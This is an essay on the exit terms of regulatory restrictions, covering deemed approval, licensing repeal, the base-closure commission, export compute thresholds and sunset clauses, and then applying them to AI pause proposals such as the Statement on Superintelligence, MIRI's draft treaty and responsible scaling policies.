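Under a 1938 law, new drugs could receive deemed approval, meaning that an application to sell one took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide and doubted the evidence that it was safe. She repeatedly told the manufacturer that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The company withdrew the application after the birth defects thalidomide had caused in Europe became known. Congress abolished automatic approval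 in 1962. Kelsey's method saved many children, but a regulator with worse reasons could use it to avoid any deadline.

Approval by default is easier to defend in narrower cases, such as early drug trials. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects. These trials are small, and the agency can halt them. By contrast, Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor, but the reactor is not automatically approved if the agency is late. For AI, default approval would suit a small experiment in a closed laboratory much better than the release of a model that nobody could recall.

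Outside reviewers seem to have more influence before a restriction exists than afterwards. Several American states ask for an independent review before they license a new occupation. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* found that legislatures declined to create 189 of the 273 licences that reviewers had not recommended and enacted the other 84, often years later. The institute campaigns against licensing, but its figures contrast sharply with Hawaii's record on barbers.

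The licensing study published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics recounts one explanation from the economist William White. New licensing rules usually exempt people already in the job, so wages rise slowly as those people retire. If the state drops the licence, newcomers can enter and wages fall immediately. Because practitioners lose from repeal faster than they gained from the licence, they resist repeal harder.

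Congress gave outside reviewers power when it wanted to close military bases. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list, and once the president had accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list, so members could not trade votes to save their own bases. Five rounds of closures, including an earlier one in 1988 under similar rules, shut more than 350 sites, and Congress never blocked a list. This is much better evidence for outside review than the occupational licences provide, and the important difference is that the closures went ahead if legislators did nothing. However, a commission with that much power can do as much harm as good if presidents fill it with people who want a particular answer.

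### Thresholds, forgone benefits and research

The United States has already had to raise a legal threshold for computing power. In 1998 exporters had to notify the government before selling certain countries, including China and Russia, a computer capable of more than 2 billion theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer by boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. The president could raise the threshold but at first had to give Congress 180 days' notice. By early 2002 the threshold was 190 billion operations a second, 95 times the original level.

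That limit could move because presidents had the power to raise it and manufacturers kept asking them to. An automatic formula would avoid the delay, but for AI it is hard to say whether the formula should raise a limit on training because chips get cheaper or lower it because methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. An unchanged limit would therefore allow more capable models each year, and raising it to match falling chip prices would allow even more capable ones. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

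A duty to count forgone benefits addresses the regulator's incentives more directly. Wegrich and colleagues found that official reviews under sunset clauses mostly ask whether a rule achieves its own aims. A reviewer who never asks about costs will tend to recommend renewal, so they consider cost criteria necessary for sunset clauses to work. In 2013 Texas added such criteria by telling its sunset commission to consider how a licence affects competition and prices. The next year the commission's staff recommended ending six health licences, including the one for dietitians, but the legislature kept them and moved them to other agencies.

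The duty can also restrain a regulator too much. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products under a law that required it to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection. A court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly compared the costs of the alternatives. The agency then made little use of its power to ban chemicals until Congress dropped the requirement in 2016. A similar duty on an AI regulator would need to allow for benefits and dangers that nobody can price precisely, or companies could use it to overturn almost any restriction in court.

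Research exemptions matter most when a restriction blocks the research that could justify lifting it. For about fifty years, a single university farm supplied nearly all the marijuana that American scientists could legally study. In 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration refused to move marijuana out of the strictest legal class, partly because there were no adequate studies of its medical value. But an exemption doesn't guarantee that a restriction will end when the evidence changes. The FAA allowed supersonic test flights, yet kept its ban for more than twenty years after the first reassuring results.

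Research that would show whether an AI system is safe may also make AI systems more capable. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicts safety researchers would therefore need official approval under a pause, and that their work would slow down as medical research does under the FDA. It would help to exempt small experiments in secure facilities, letting them start after 30 days unless the regulator objected, as early drug trials do.

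### The exit terms of AI proposals

Published proposals for an AI pause use few of these devices. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would end on its own. But a length of time alone doesn't reflect the danger. Astral Codex Ten reports that when supporters and opponents of a pause held a debate in 2023, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a plain six-month pause. One objection was that an overhang would build up during the pause.

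Longer pauses need a way to decide when to end them. The table compares the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and conditional pauses, which begin only when tests show that a model has become too dangerous for its safeguards.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | By default |
|---|---|---|---|
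| Statement on Superintelligence | It names nobody | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | The ban stays |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | The treaty sets no test for ending the ban | The ban stays, but emergency changes lapse after 30 days |
| Conditional pause by a company | The company | Tests of the model and its safeguards | Work continues until a test triggers a pause |

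The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* contains the text of the Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and with "strong public buy-in". It does not define "broad" or "strong". In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. As long as opinion stays near that, nobody could reasonably claim a consensus on safety. A consensus could also form for bad reasons, for instance if most of the qualified experts worked for companies that wanted the ban lifted.

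Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* records an argument over the statement's exit terms. The policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that called for never building superintelligence. He objected to a ban that lasts until someone proves safety, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed that the drafters added the exit as a compromise for people like Ball.

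Mowshowitz also signed. He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, but thinks people could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The physicist Max Tegmark defended the lack of detail by pointing out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of a petition, but if a legislature copied the wording into law, officials would have no way to tell when the ban should end.

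MIRI's draft is far more precise about how the ban works than about how it ends. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for smaller runs above 10²². The agreement would last indefinitely. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, would hold a review conference every three years, but either government could veto any change. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other countries could still use force to stop it from building superintelligence.

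In a hypothetical example, a ban is reviewed every three years, and each government has a 30% chance of favouring its end at any review. One government acting alone would take 10 years on average to end the ban, while two that had to agree but decided independently would take about 33. Real governments would see much of the same evidence, so the difference should be smaller, but either could hold out for concessions on something else.

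Scher and colleagues intend the treaty to resist pressure to relax it, and think the halt may need to last decades. In the paper accompanying the draft, they suggest conditions for lifting restrictions, including a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and a consensus that the methods work. They add that leaders might want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power too. Each extra condition could keep the ban in place after the danger that justified it has passed.

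The draft contains some of the devices that help a restriction adapt. The head of its technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This sunset clause limits sudden tightening, which is where a regulatory ratchet usually begins. The technical body could also permit larger training runs for safety evaluations, and presume approval for medium-sized runs in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. It could test the models that countries are still allowed to train and use the results to revise the limits. But the Council could veto any of these decisions.

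Conditional pauses put the burden of proof on those who want to stop. *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) supports responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise to stop if a model's abilities outgrow their safeguards. Holden Karnofsky hopes that people who think the danger is remote will accept a pause that begins only if tests prove them wrong. One reader objected that Anthropic's policy at the time did not say how long a pause would last or what would allow work to restart. A promise to stop until particular safeguards are ready does imply an exit, but the company would judge its own readiness while competitors caught up, so it would be more likely to end the pause too soon than too late. Karnofsky thinks company policies are no substitute for regulation. He discloses a conflict of interest, as he is married to Anthropic's president.

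If everyone shared his views, Karnofsky would prefer a worldwide pause that ends in steps. Developers could go somewhat further once it was clear how to do so with negligible risk of catastrophe, then would stop again before the risk grew. He warns that an easily reversed pause can be worse than none. A weakly enforced executive order that the next president was likely to cancel might only make progress faster later. Belrose expects the decision to lift any pause to become a partisan fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

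Legislators could combine Karnofsky's steps with the method Congress used to close military bases. Every two years, an outside commission would examine tests of the strongest permitted models and decide whether to propose a higher limit. Any increase it proposed would take effect unless the legislature voted it down. A mistaken increase would allow somewhat stronger models instead of ending the whole ban. But this works only if danger grows gradually enough for tests at one step to give warning about the next. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that even a modest increase from the models of the day might produce one capable of catastrophe.
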